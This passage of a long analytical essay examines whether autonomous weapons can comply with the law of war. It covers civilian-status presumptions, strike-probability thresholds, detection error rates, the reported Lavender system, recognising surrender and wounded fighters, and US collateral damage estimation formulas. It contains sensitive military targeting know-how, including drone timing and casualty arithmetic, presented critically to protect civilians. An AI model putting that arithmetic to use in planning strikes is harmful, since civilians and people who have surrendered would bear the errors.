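The United States long rejected the presumption. Its Law of War Manual, first issued in 2015, stated that customary law contained no such rule and that one would require more certainty than commanders can realistically have in war. The manual also warned that enemies would exploit the rule by hiding among civilians. The Department of Defense reversed its position in July 2023. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives, but commanders may still act quickly on good-faith assessments of that information.

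Nasu and Watts consider the new wording broader than the treaty's because it applies from the outset, not only in cases of doubt. They regard it as unsettled whether the presumption is customary law. In Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision – Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, a former military lawyer objects that some doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that advisers cannot tell a commander how much certainty overcomes the presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, also found that the changes created confusion about how to implement them.

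A presumption, however it is worded, protects people only if someone applies it. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that American forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since the Pentagon made deep cuts to its programme for reducing civilian harm. This does not establish that the cuts caused the deaths, but it suggests that a rule in a manual is weak evidence of what forces do in practice.

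The presumption of civilian status affects the design of the classifier. Software that must label every person either "fighter" or "civilian" will label someone a fighter when it estimates a 51% probability that they are one. To respect the presumption, the designers have to make "civilian" the default, require positive evidence before the software labels anyone a fighter, and decide how much evidence is enough.

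### A threshold for striking

Decision theory offers a way to set that level. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a lawful target, *B* the benefit of striking a lawful target, and *C* the cost of striking a protected person. If holding fire counts as zero, the expected value of a strike is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. This is zero or more when

*p* ≥ *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The threshold is 0.5 if a wrong strike is as bad as a right one is good, 0.9 if it is nine times as bad, and 0.99 if it is 99 times as bad.

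Holding fire often has positive value, because a drone that waits may get a better view. If waiting has an expected value of *W*, the threshold for firing rises to (*C* + *W*) / (*B* + *C*). With *C* at nine times *B* and *W* at half of *B*, the threshold is 0.95. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target also supports a higher threshold, because an attacker who can easily look again has less excuse for acting on the first look.

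The considerations in the formula resemble those in the legal guidance. According to the ICRC, the standard of doubt must reflect the certainty that an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. The standard depends, among other things, on the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation, and the harm that a mistake could do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people. But neither the treaty nor the guidance gives values for *B* and *C*, and states have never agreed on any. The ICRC argues that assessments of a person's status are qualitative and cannot be reduced to numbers for a target profile.

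The formula also permits too much. If the target were so important that *B* was nine times *C*, the threshold would fall to 0.1, and a commander could attack someone who was 90% likely to be a civilian. The presumption rules that out. Even on Norway's approach, in which the importance of an attack affects how much doubt is tolerable, it would be hard to say that such a person had been given the benefit of the doubt. The formula therefore cannot set the minimum certainty the law requires, and can at best show when an attacker should demand more.

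Designers of a weapon that strikes people must still choose the score at which it strikes. If they set that score at 0.9, they have in effect judged a wrong strike to be nine times as bad as a right one is good, even if they never discussed it. It seems better for a state to make that choice openly than to leave it in a configuration file.

The number is only useful if the software is well calibrated. In the earlier vehicle example, the share of correct identifications fell from 96% to 66% where fewer of the vehicles were military. Suppose software that classifies people suffered the same drop but still reported 96%. If *C* is nine times *B*, each strike would appear to have an expected value of +0.6*B*, but the true value would be −2.4*B*. The weapon would pass the 0.9 test every time, even if the threshold were raised to 0.95, and its strikes would do more harm than good on average.

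Even with a perfectly calibrated system, about ten of every 100 people given a 0.9 probability of being lawful targets will be protected. A soldier who makes one such decision may never learn that it was wrong, but an army that makes thousands can predict roughly how many protected people it will attack.

### Errors in detecting weapons and people

A visible weapon is the most obvious sign that someone is a fighter, and civilian security systems provide some evidence of how well machines detect weapons. In 2024 the New York police tested AI-assisted scanners at 20 subway stations. The department reported 2,749 scans, which found 12 knives and no guns and produced 118 false alarms. About nine in ten alarms were therefore false, mostly because so few passengers carried weapons. These were walk-through scanners, not cameras on drones, and a false alarm in a station only delays a passenger briefly.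 With *C* that low, a sensitive setting makes sense, but the same setting on a weapon would be disastrous.

Camera systems make mistakes too. In October 2025, a system at a high school in Baltimore County flagged a student's crumpled crisp packet as a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. School security staff had already reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the police came anyway because the principal had not seen the cancellation. This single case gives no error rate, but it shows that human review helps only if the result reaches whoever is about to act.

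Even perfect weapon detection would not show whether a person is a fighter or a civilian, because guards, farmers and police officers carry guns in many war zones. The ICRC says that civilians who use necessary and proportionate force against soldiers who are looting, raping or murdering keep their protection, since they are defending themselves rather than helping one side defeat the other.

Software may also miss some people more often than others. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight pedestrian detectors of the kind used in research on self-driving cars. Detection accuracy was 19.67% higher for adults than for children and 7.52% higher for people with light skin than for those with dark skin, but differed by only about 1% between men and women. The detectors were tested on street scenes, so these figures do not apply to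 thermal or aerial images, and skin tone may matter much less in thermal images. Children could well remain harder to detect because they are smaller.

The consequences of missing a child depend on what the weapon uses the detector for. If the detector searches for targets, the weapon does not attack a child the detector misses. If it checks for bystanders before a strike on somebody else, a missed child may die because the software classified the street as empty. An average accuracy figure would hide this difference, so a force would need to test each function separately, and for each group of people it expects to find in the area.

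### Lavender

The best-known attempt to classify people by software is Lavender, a system the Israeli army reportedly used to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the groups' military wings. The score was reportedly based on signs such as being in a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often, not on camera images. At its peak, according to the report, Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people.

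According to these sources, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found the system about 90% accurate, and then authorised its wide use. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Those wrongly marked reportedly included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people with the same name as a militant. The number of people marked depended on where the officers set the cut-off score.

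The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The public record does not show which account is right. In both accounts, people decided on the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon.

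If the reported figures are correct, a 10% error rate across 37,000 names would mean that about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. This is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. The other 90% were not necessarily lawful targets either. As reported, the check measured whether people were linked to Hamas, while the ICRC's test is whether they had a continuous combat function. Someone who ran the group's payroll could have been counted as correctly marked and still have been a civilian.

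### Recognition and judgement

In *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* (2020), the legal scholar Elliot Winter argued that machines might become better than people at recognising what is in front of them, but not at judging what that means for a person's legal status.

Progress since then has not followed that division neatly. Recognition has improved greatly but remains uneven, as the inconsistent answers in *Humanity's First Exam* showed. Models have also become far better at reasoning from a written description. A current model could very probably apply the three criteria to the theft from the base and explain its answer if it had a full account, including whom the thief had called and where the van was heading.

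In the field, often nobody has those facts. If a drone's camera shows a person loading crates into a van, a soldier watching the video can't tell where the crates are going any better than a machine can. The soldier can ask headquarters or wait, and so could a networked AI system with access to intelligence reports. A munition that has lost its radio link has only its own sensors and the data it stored before launch.

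Good reasoning about written cases is also weak evidence of good judgement from video, because whoever wrote the case has already picked out the facts that matter. In Elorian's test, the models that mistook an aircraft's crew for visitors missed a decisive clue that was clearly visible.

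## Recognising surrender and wounded fighters

An enemy soldier in uniform is the easiest person to classify as a lawful target, but is no longer one after surrendering or being wounded too badly to fight. This can happen within seconds, without any change in uniform. Even *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, which defends autonomous weapons, gives the difficulty of recognising such people as part of the standard objection to these weapons.

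### People who are out of the fight

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat, meaning anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. They are protected only while they commit no hostile acts and do not try to escape. The ICRC's study of customary law contains the same rule, and killing a soldier who has surrendered is a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court. Article 40 forbids ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening an enemy with this, or fighting on that basis, an offence traditionally called denial of quarter.

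Article 41 protects anyone whom the attacker recognises as hors de combat or who, "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. An attacker who could easily have seen a soldier's raised hands cannot claim as a defence that he did not look. But the rule does not make every missed surrender unlawful. In the 1991 Gulf War, American tanks fitted with ploughs broke through Iraqi defences and filled in the trenches, burying soldiers who had tried to surrender. An American report on the incident argued that the issue was reasonableness, and that a soldier who fights until the last moment runs the risk that the attackers will not notice the surrender or cannot halt the assault in time.

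Which checks are reasonable depends partly on the equipment available. A commander who has an enemy pinned down at a distance and has good binoculars or night-vision goggles may have to use them to check for a surrender before attacking. If a weapon's camera is already pointing at the person, it would be hard to argue that checking for surrender was not feasible.

Fighters who want to surrender must make that clear. Attackers generally do not have to offer them the chance first, but aircrew who parachute from an aircraft in distress must get a chance to surrender after landing in enemy territory, unless they are plainly engaging in a hostile act. Retreat does not count as surrender, so a weapon need not spare everyone who is moving away from it. American forces attacked retreating Iraqi troops in 1991, and the Department of Defense replied to critics that a retreating force remains dangerous.

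Wounded soldiers may be unable to give any signal. The law protects them if they can no longer defend themselves, so a soldier who keeps shooting despite a broken leg is still a lawful target. According to the ICRC, a wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy's lines in search of medical care. On camera, moving towards the enemy's lines could look like an attack.

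### Signals of surrender

No treaty lists the signals that count as surrender. The ICRC defines surrender as an act by which soldiers make clear to the enemy that they intend to stop fighting. They may raise their hands, discard their weapons, show a white flag or use any other suitable signal. Many military manuals accept raised hands and discarded weapons. But the official commentary on the Protocol says that soldiers taken by surprise can surrender by raising their hands even if they are still carrying weapons. Software that spared only people without a visible rifle would therefore kill some soldiers who were surrendering.

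States disagree about what a white flag means. The manuals of Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic treat it as a sign of surrender, while those of the United States, Canada and Côte d'Ivoire treat it as a request to negotiate or communicate. The British manual also gives the second meaning but adds that in practice the flag has come to indicate surrender when individual soldiers or small parties show it during a fight.

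Uncertainty about who is surrendering has led to deaths. In the battle for Goose Green during the 1982 Falklands War, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and a British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they thought was a surrender. Enemy fire killed all three. An American military handbook suggests that one group of Argentines may have been surrendering while another fought on, perhaps without having seen the flag. Recognising a white flag would not enable a machine to determine which soldiers were surrendering.

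Sparrow (2015) found in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that the difficulty of recognising surrender varies greatly with the kind of warfare. The table combines the usual signals with that assessment.

| Who surrenders | Usual signal | Difficulty for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers on foot | Weapons down and hands raised, sometimes a white flag | Severe, especially in towns and jungle |
| Tank crew | Turret reversed, hatches open, crew on or beside the tank | Moderate, because the outline changes visibly |
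| Submarine | A message by underwater telephone, or surfacing with a white flag and the crew on deck | Moderate |
| Warship | Flag lowered, or signals by flag and light | Low, because machines already read such signals fairly well |
| Aircraft in flight | None that is widely accepted | The question hardly arises |

### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Sparrow wrote about the ethics of these weapons and left their legality to lawyers. Sparrow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a weapon can already identify enemy soldiers, for instance by looking for a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. To respect surrender, it must also recognise what those soldiers are doing, such as dropping their weapons, leaving cover and putting their hands up.

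Sparrow argues that recognising surrender requires recognising intentions, not just gestures, because signals vary between countries and between types of unit. Soldiers who surrender intend to stop fighting and place themselves under the enemy's control. They intend the enemy to perceive this, and they intend to make it so plain that failing to perceive it would be negligent or unreasonable. People infer such intentions from small cues, using abilities that evolved over millions of years, and Sparrow expected machines to struggle to match those abilities for years or even decades.

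The weapon must also tell real surrenders from fake ones, which is even harder because a soldier faking surrender tries to give the same signal.

Sparrow sets out three possible standards for how good a machine would have to be. It could match what soldiers actually achieve, what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, or something close to perfection. Someone who judges the rules of war by their results should accept the lowest standard, since a machine that meets it does no more harm than the soldier it replaces, but anyone who thinks each surrendered soldier has a right not to be attacked will want at least the middle one. The words "should be recognized" in Article 41 seem closest to the middle standard, since under them an attacker does not have to be perfect but cannot use other soldiers' carelessness as an excuse.

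In 2015 Sparrow wrote that even the best computer vision could not reliably recognise objects in real time from a moving platform across a range of environments. Detectors now do this routinely, though unevenly, so that part of the argument has dated more than the part about intention.

Sparrow also considered ways around the problem. A weapon could ask a person for permission before each attack, but it would then no longer be autonomous and would be useless where the enemy jams its radio. It could attack only people who are firing at that moment, since they have clearly not surrendered. But enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing when it came near, which the law allows them to do, and the weapon could not attack soldiers who were moving or taking up positions. Aiming only at the enemy's guns, or using weapons meant not to kill, would reduce the danger without removing it. Sparrow thought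 the most promising option was to confine autonomous weapons to kinds of warfare in which surrender is rare or easy to recognise, such as combat between aircraft or against submarines, which would leave attacks on infantry to humans.

### What the machine would have to do

A small drone that finds and attacks soldiers on foot shows how the parts of the task interact. Suppose it dives at 30 metres per second and carries two cameras with a 60-degree field of view, a colour camera 1,920 pixels wide and a thermal camera 640 pixels wide. At distance *d*, each camera's picture covers a width of 2*d* × tan 30°, or about 1.15*d*. Dividing a camera's pixel width by that distance in metres gives the number of pixels per metre on a person seen from the side.

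| Distance | Time to impact | Standing person, colour camera | Hand 10 cm wide, colour camera | Standing person, thermal camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 3.3 s | 30 pixels | 1.7 pixels | 10 pixels |
| 50 m | 1.7 s | 60 pixels | 3.3 pixels | 20 pixels |
| 25 m | 0.8 s | 120 pixels | 6.7 pixels | 40 pixels |

Gesture-recognition software usually estimates the positions of the shoulders, elbows, wrists and other joints, then classifies the pose. At 100 metres in good light, it might detect raised arms, but it would have little chance of detecting whether the hands were empty. Poses are also harder to classify from a drone overhead, because arms raised towards the camera appear shortened. The ICRC warns that, in sensor data, a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises their hands could look much like one about to shoulder a weapon and fire.

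The drone also needs time to abort. If its software needs two seconds to recognise a surrender and decide, and the drone can then swerve at twice the acceleration of gravity, it needs about another 1.2 seconds to miss the soldier by 15 metres. The soldier would have to start signalling at least 3.2 seconds before impact, when the drone is still nearly 100 metres away and its picture is poorest. If the drone disarmed its warhead instead of swerving, the soldier could start signalling as late as two seconds before impact, when the drone is 60 metres away, but it might still hit the soldier at more than 100 kilometres an hour.

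Better design would ease these limits. A zoom lens with a third of the field of view would put roughly three times as many pixels on the person but would show less of their surroundings. The drone could also hover and watch before it dives, which would give the soldier time to surrender or to shoot it down. A force that programmes its drones to dive at once has chosen surprise over a chance to recognise surrender. Given how the American report described last-moment surrenders, missing a signal that begins one second before impact would probably not break the law, but it is much harder to excuse missing one that a soldier has been giving for half a minute.

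Many cases cannot be settled from a single picture. A soldier lying face down beside a rifle may be unconscious or may be taking aim. The evidence may be something that happened a minute earlier, such as an explosion that threw the soldier to the ground, which a weapon that has just arrived would not have recorded. In a swarm, one drone may wound a soldier and another may classify the same person as a new target seconds later, unless the drones share sensor data and can match it to the same person. Smoke, trees and jamming interfere with this.

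Inferring the intention would then require interpreting the movements in their setting. A soldier who walks empty-handed towards the drone's own side may be surrendering, but if comrades are firing from behind, the soldier may be taking part in a trick or fleeing them. General AI models can reason about such possibilities, but earlier tests of visual reasoning showed that they can miss a decisive clue in plain view. A small drone may also lack the computing power to run them.

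A test of surrender recognition would have to vary the person's injuries and the distance, angle and light, as well as the gesture. Results from volunteers who raise both hands towards a camera in daylight would be weak evidence that a system can recognise the surrender of a soldier with one injured arm, seen from above at dusk. The testers would need to report missed surrenders and false detections separately, by distance, angle and light, and measure how early the system recognises each signal. A system that recognises 95% of surrenders by the end of a ten-second video might recognise very few in the first two seconds. Wounded people are harder to imitate than surrendering ones because they do not follow a convention that an actor could learn.

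### Feigned surrender

Pretending to surrender in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy is perfidy, which the law forbids because it makes soldiers reluctant to accept real surrenders. A machine that reliably spared anyone who made a known gesture would give the enemy a strong reason to fake it. Soldiers could drop their rifles when a drone appeared, wait for it to leave, and pick them up again.

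Sparrow calls faking surrender to a drone both unethical and illegal. In the Lieber Institute's *LAWS Debate at the United Nations* (2021), law professor Hitoshi Nasu argues that the ban on perfidy generally does not cover it. Perfidy requires that the betrayal results in someone's death, injury or, for parties to the Protocol, capture, and fooling a drone harms nobody directly. Nasu's reading fits the treaty's definition better, though the trick could still become perfidy if soldiers advanced because their drone had reported a surrender, and the supposed prisoners then shot them. Using a white flag for the trick would raise a separate problem, because Article 38 of the Protocol forbids deliberate misuse of the flag of truce.

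If faking surrender is legal and works, it will be common. If 100 soldiers signal surrender to a force's drones and only ten mean it, drones that respect the signal will spare 90 soldiers who will fight again, while drones that ignore it will kill ten people the law protects. The force will be tempted to set the software to ignore the signal, or to require so much evidence that few of the ten would survive. But soldiers who mean to surrender remain protected even if others have faked it. Sparrow points out that even against a unit that has tricked the weapon before, an attacker would need to be very confident both that the first surrender was false and that the unit has the same intention now.

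Soldiers who accept a surrender usually protect themselves by giving prisoners orders, such as to come forward, lie down or keep still. Prisoners who refuse reasonable orders lose their legal protection. A drone that cannot give orders, or cannot tell whether anyone is obeying them, lacks this safeguard. It also cannot take prisoners. Sparrow notes that if no troops are near enough to take custody of soldiers who have surrendered to a machine, those soldiers may be entitled to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time, even if their surrender was genuine.

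Nasu therefore wants states to agree on a surrender protocol that machines can recognise and carry out, combined with some way of taking the people who surrender out of action. Sparrow had considered a technical version, in which military units would carry beacons that broadcast a surrender signal on an agreed frequency. This could work for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, but it is much harder to imagine for every infantry soldier, let alone for insurgents. For beacons to solve the problem, states would also have to accept that machines may attack anyone who has not switched one on, whatever else that person does. Soldiers with a lost beacon or a flat battery could then not surrender to a machine.

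### Surrenders to aircraft, drones and robots

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island waved white cloths at a Pioneer, a small unarmed drone that the American battleship *Wisconsin* used to direct its guns. They had learned that shelling tended to follow the drone. The drone only supplied video, and operators on the ship saw the signal on their screen and understood it. The case therefore shows that people can recognise a surrender through a camera.

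In Iraq in 2007, the crew of an American Apache helicopter attacked a truck carrying two insurgents. According to military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010, the crew radioed headquarters that the men had come out of the truck wanting to surrender. Headquarters passed on a military lawyer's advice that people cannot surrender to aircraft and that the two were still valid targets. The crew eventually killed both. The scholar Adam Roberts called the advice "dogmatic and wrong", because people on the ground can surrender to an aircraft if they do so clearly enough.

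The helicopter's crew had recognised the surrender, but headquarters applied the wrong legal rule to it. A machine with better vision would not have changed the outcome if its designers had followed the same legal advice, and they might have written the mistake into every copy of the software. A correct rule in the software, however, would not have depended on which lawyer was on duty.

Ukraine has made surrender to drones an organised practice. In late 2022 it published instructions for Russian soldiers on how to surrender to a drone. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. The operators dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he walked behind it to Ukrainian lines. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said that it had taken prisoners in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots, which its soldiers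 controlled remotely.

People watched and decided in each of these Ukrainian cases, so the cases are not evidence that autonomous weapons can recognise surrender. They do suggest a way to deal with faked surrenders. A soldier who leaves their weapon behind and follows a drone for a kilometre under observation gives far better evidence of intent than raised hands alone, and ends up in custody. Software could probably check most of those steps. But the procedure takes a long time, requires someone to receive the prisoner, and cannot be carried out by a munition that can only dive or fly on.

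### Denial of quarter

A single missed surrender is usually a mistake about one person, but Nasu argues that deploying autonomous weapons that cannot adequately identify and spare people who are surrendering or wounded is contrary to the ban on denying quarter. The ICRC says more cautiously that targeting people with weapons that cannot recognise a clear surrender, or an obviously defenceless person, may violate the ban depending on the circumstances. It is especially concerned about swarms and other large-scale use, because the user could expect many strikes on people already out of the fight.

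The number of strikes matters because it changes what a commander knows. Suppose that 2% of the enemy soldiers a weapon finds have surrendered or are incapacitated, and that the weapon cannot tell them from the others. Each strike then has a 2% chance of hitting a protected person. Over 50 strikes, the chance of hitting at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A commander who orders 1,000 strikes should expect to hit about 20 protected people, and so cannot call the result an accident.

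Foreseeing such deaths is not the same as fighting on the basis that nobody shall survive. For Sparrow, the deciding question is whether the ban requires a force to safeguard the enemy's opportunity to surrender or only forbids deliberately denying it. The narrower reading has some support in the rule that attackers need not offer a chance to surrender before they strike. But that rule concerns people who have not yet tried to surrender. If the only enemy a soldier can reach is a machine that never responds to surrender, the soldier has no effective way to surrender, and the commander who sent the machine knows this.

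If drones attack a trench just ahead of infantry who are ready to take prisoners, soldiers there may still survive by surrendering to the infantry. A swarm that searches a valley for days with no friendly troops nearby comes close to a policy of no survivors, even if the commander would have preferred a more capable weapon. The second case seems to fit the words of Article 40, but no treaty text settles whether it is enough for a commander to know there will be no survivors without intending it.

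The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog post of 3 December, renewed the organisation's call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC argues that a ban would work best if states agreed on it before anyone developed such weapons. It may already be late for that, since according to Nasu the Turkish company STM has developed the Kargu-2, a small drone that can select and attack people autonomously and was reportedly used in Libya.

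### The comparison with artillery

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that an artillery shell cannot detect a white flag either, and nobody thinks this makes artillery unlawful. As Nasu notes, modern forces commonly attack targets they cannot see. Sparrow offers a closer comparison, the homing torpedo, which may travel for up to 40 minutes at its maximum range. If the target ship surrendered in that time, its destruction would be a tragedy, but the person who fired would not have committed a crime, because the ship was a lawful target when the torpedo was launched.

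Sparrow accepts this reasoning for weapons on what the article calls a tight leash, which strike soon after launch and choose among a few targets that a person is already watching. That person can check for surrender before firing. A weapon on a long leash may search a wide area for hours and pick targets that nobody had in view at launch, so no person has checked whether a particular soldier has surrendered, and the weapon cannot check either. Sparrow is undecided whether a low average risk is enough if the duty to take precautions is owed to each individual. Tethered naval mines and anti-tank mines remain lawful although they cannot recognise surrender, which is a reason not to treat every long-leash weapon as forbidden.

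The comparison with artillery is also weaker for weapons that pick out people at close range, because they make a particular person the object of attack. An artillery crew fires at a position, and a soldier who has surrendered inside it may be an incidental casualty of an attack on the others. Lawyers can defend such a death if the harm was not excessive. A drone that selects one soldier and dives has made that soldier the object of attack, which Article 41 forbids if the soldier is hors de combat.

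Second, the information exists at the moment of the strike. Nobody in an artillery crew can see the raised hands, and no sensor in an ordinary shell records them. A drone's camera may record them clearly for several seconds while its software detects only the shape of a person. If a commander can have a duty to use binoculars, it is difficult to see why a force could escape a similar duty by leaving surrender recognition out of its software. The force could fairly answer that such recognition was not technically feasible, but that answer becomes weaker as the software improves, and the same limitation is a reason not to use the drone against people.

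## Estimating civilian harm before a strike

An attack on a lawful target can still kill civilians nearby. The proportionality rule therefore requires an attacker to forecast the civilian harm and then weigh it against the military advantage. The weighing is a value judgement, but the forecast concerns facts, such as who will be near the explosion and what it will do to them. Armed forces have treated the forecast as a calculation for years, so it seems the easiest part of the rule to automate.

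### The American method

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction for the American armed forces, is one detailed public description of how to estimate civilian harm before a strike. A Joint Chiefs course syllabus from August 2026 refers to a July 2024 edition, so some details may have changed.

Analysts first confirm that the target has been identified and that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. They then work through up to five levels. At each of the first four, they draw a hazard area around the target and look for civilians or civilian objects inside it. The radius combines the reach of the weapon's main effects with the likely errors in locating the target and delivering the weapon. If the area is clear, the estimate is normally "low" and they can stop. Otherwise they go up a level, where a more specific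 choice of weapon usually shrinks the area but leaves the attacker with fewer options.

| Level | What the analysts consider | What a "low" estimate allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The target's function, its surroundings and one radius that covers almost every conventional American weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | A radius for guided munitions in general | Guided munitions only |
| 3 | A particular warhead, fuze and means of delivery | That combination |
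| 4 | How nearby buildings are constructed, usually with a fuze that delays the explosion until the warhead is underground or inside the target | That combination, with its fuze setting |
| 5 | How many people are likely to be in each affected place by day, by night and during special events | A strike at times when the estimate stays within a set limit |

At the first three levels, the edge of the hazard area is where a standing, unprotected person would have less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. At level 4, the threshold is based on structural damage instead. Analysts assume that most civilians are indoors, where the main danger is a collapsing building.

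Only level 5 produces a number of casualties. For each affected place, analysts calculate

casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet / 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor).

The casualty factor has only two values. For a guided bomb with a delayed fuze, it is 1.0 for people outdoors and for any building that reaches into the inner half of the hazard radius, and 0.25 for buildings that reach only the outer half.

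Suppose a block of flats has three floors of 40 by 50 feet, or 6,000 square feet in all, and 3,000 square feet of that lie within the outer half of the radius. If the regional table lists four people per 1,000 square feet at night, the estimate is 3 × 4 × 0.25 = 3 casualties. If it lists two by day, the estimate is 1.5, which analysts round up to 2.

They compare the total with a casualty cutoff in the rules of engagement. With a cutoff of 2, they would rate this strike "low" but restrict it to daytime. If the estimate exceeded the cutoff at all hours, the strike would need approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated that authority. The cutoff determines who may approve a strike, not whether the harm would be excessive.

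According to Defense Daily, the United States removed the civilian casualty cutoff from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski, a former human rights adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that without such a number, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. The Pentagon says its estimation process is rigorous and that it updates the process routinely.

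### What the American method leaves out

A computer could do this arithmetic instantly, but the inputs are coarse. A building that just reaches the inner half of the radius counts four times as much as one just outside that half, although the blast would be nearly the same at both. If the imagery is more than 90 days old, analysts must warn the commander of the added risk. Even recent imagery doesn't show who is living in the buildings.

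The estimate leaves out passers-by and passing cars unless analysts can predict their presence with reasonable certainty. It also leaves out malfunctions and secondary explosions, such as when a bomb sets off an ammunition store. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that blast debris has proved a significant hazard in operations and that its effects remain uncharacterised. They also warn that analysts should never present the estimate as a precise casualty count.

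When time is short, aircrew or forward observers may make a quicker estimate, which the Joint Chiefs call a degraded form of the method. Software could run the full calculation in the same time if it had the inputs, which would be an advantage for an autonomous weapon that finds its own targets.

According to a footnote in the instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target, an error made before analysts calculate the expected harm. If they mistake a family's car for one full of fighters, they may estimate no civilian harm from a strike on an otherwise empty road, although everyone in the car is a civilian. Misidentification therefore distorts the estimate of harm as well as the choice of target.

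### Expected harm and its spread

The general calculation behind such estimates is a sum over all the places that a strike could affect. For each place *i*, let *p*ᵢ be the chance that people are there, *n*ᵢ their number if they are, and *h*ᵢ the chance that each is harmed. Then

expected harm = Σ *p*ᵢ × *n*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that a family of eight is in the house next to the target, and each person there would have a 50% chance of being harmed. The expected number of people harmed is 0.7 × 8 × 0.5 = 2.8. That figure averages two very different situations. Either the house is empty and nobody is harmed, or the family is at home and the strike harms about four of them.

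The average also hides how the risks to different people are connected. The table compares three cases with the same mean.

| Assumption | Mean | Nobody harmed | Five or more harmed | All eight harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person is at home, and is harmed, independently of the others | 2.8 | 3% | 11% | 0.02% |
| All eight are at home or all are out; each is harmed independently | 2.8 | 30% | 25% | 0.3% |
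| All eight are at home or all are out; the house collapses on everyone or on nobody | 2.8 | 65% | 35% | 35% |

A force with a cutoff of three would treat these cases alike. The treaty refers to harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause, but "expected" in law need not mean the statistical average. A commander who knows of a 35% chance of harming an entire family could hardly leave that risk out of the forecast because the average is 2.8.

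The spread also matters because a commander can often find out which situation is real. The forecast falls from 2.8 to zero if a drone crew watches the whole family leave, and rises to 4 if the crew watches them come home. The duty to take feasible precautions is a reason to make that check, but a commander who receives only the average can't tell how much the check could change the forecast.

Chance errors tend to cancel out over many strikes. In 100 independent strikes under the middle assumption, the total would probably fall within about 45 of the expected 280. Errors shared by all the estimates add up instead. If families were at home 90% of the time, the expected total would be 360, and no one could detect the mistake from a single strike.

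### Indirect effects

The ICRC holds that an attacker must consider all direct and indirect civilian harm that is reasonably foreseeable when planning the attack and activating the weapon. Indirect harm must be causally linked to the attack, but it may occur at any distance and long afterwards. Damage to civilian objects also counts, so a forecast that covers only casualties is incomplete.

Indirect harm can exceed direct harm. Suppose a strike on an electricity substation hits nobody but has a 50% chance of stopping a water plant that serves 40,000 people. If the stoppage would make one in 1,000 of them seriously ill, the expected harm is 0.5 × 40,000 × 0.001 = 20 people, about seven times the figure for the house. The result depends on whether the plant has a generator, how much fuel it holds and whether repair crews can reach it, none of which can be learned from weapons tests.

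The American method covers some indirect effects. Specialist agencies estimate casualties from chemical releases, radiation and floods, and analysts add these to the total. Power cuts get much less attention. Analysts still rate a strike "low" if it will unavoidably damage a civilian power line but there are no other concerns nearby, and the casualty worksheet has no line for hospital patients who lose electricity.

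Better software could help here, since engineers already model how failures spread through power and water networks. An attacker would need data on the enemy's network, including repairs and improvised connections made during the war. As such models improve, attackers will also find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

### What machines do well and what they lack

Machines are best at modelling the weapon itself. The American hazard radii come from weapons tests, combat observations and physics-based computer models, and analysts may use approved software to calculate how much walls or terrain would shield a building.

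Software can also search for a less harmful way to carry out the same attack. Most lethal effects occur ahead of the warhead, so attacking from a different direction could spare a house. Moving the aim point may take another house out of the hazard area. Four warheads, three fuze settings, ten aim points, 36 directions of attack and 24 possible hours give 103,680 combinations. A computer with a fast model of weapon effects could compare them all, while a human team would probably try only a few. Such a search could serve the duty to minimise civilian harm well.

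But the safest option depends on where people are. An explosion in the air does less damage to buildings than one on the ground, but it spreads fragments more effectively among people in the open. It may therefore be safer when civilians are indoors but far more dangerous when they are queuing outside for bread. A program with the wrong information about where civilians are could search all 103,680 combinations and still choose one of the worst.

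A drone that has just arrived has no record of who entered a house earlier, and an ordinary thermal camera cannot detect people through the walls. Residents who fled last week may have returned to collect food or look after a relative. Human analysts often lack this information too, but they may be able to question an informant or telephone a neighbour, which a munition without a radio link cannot do.

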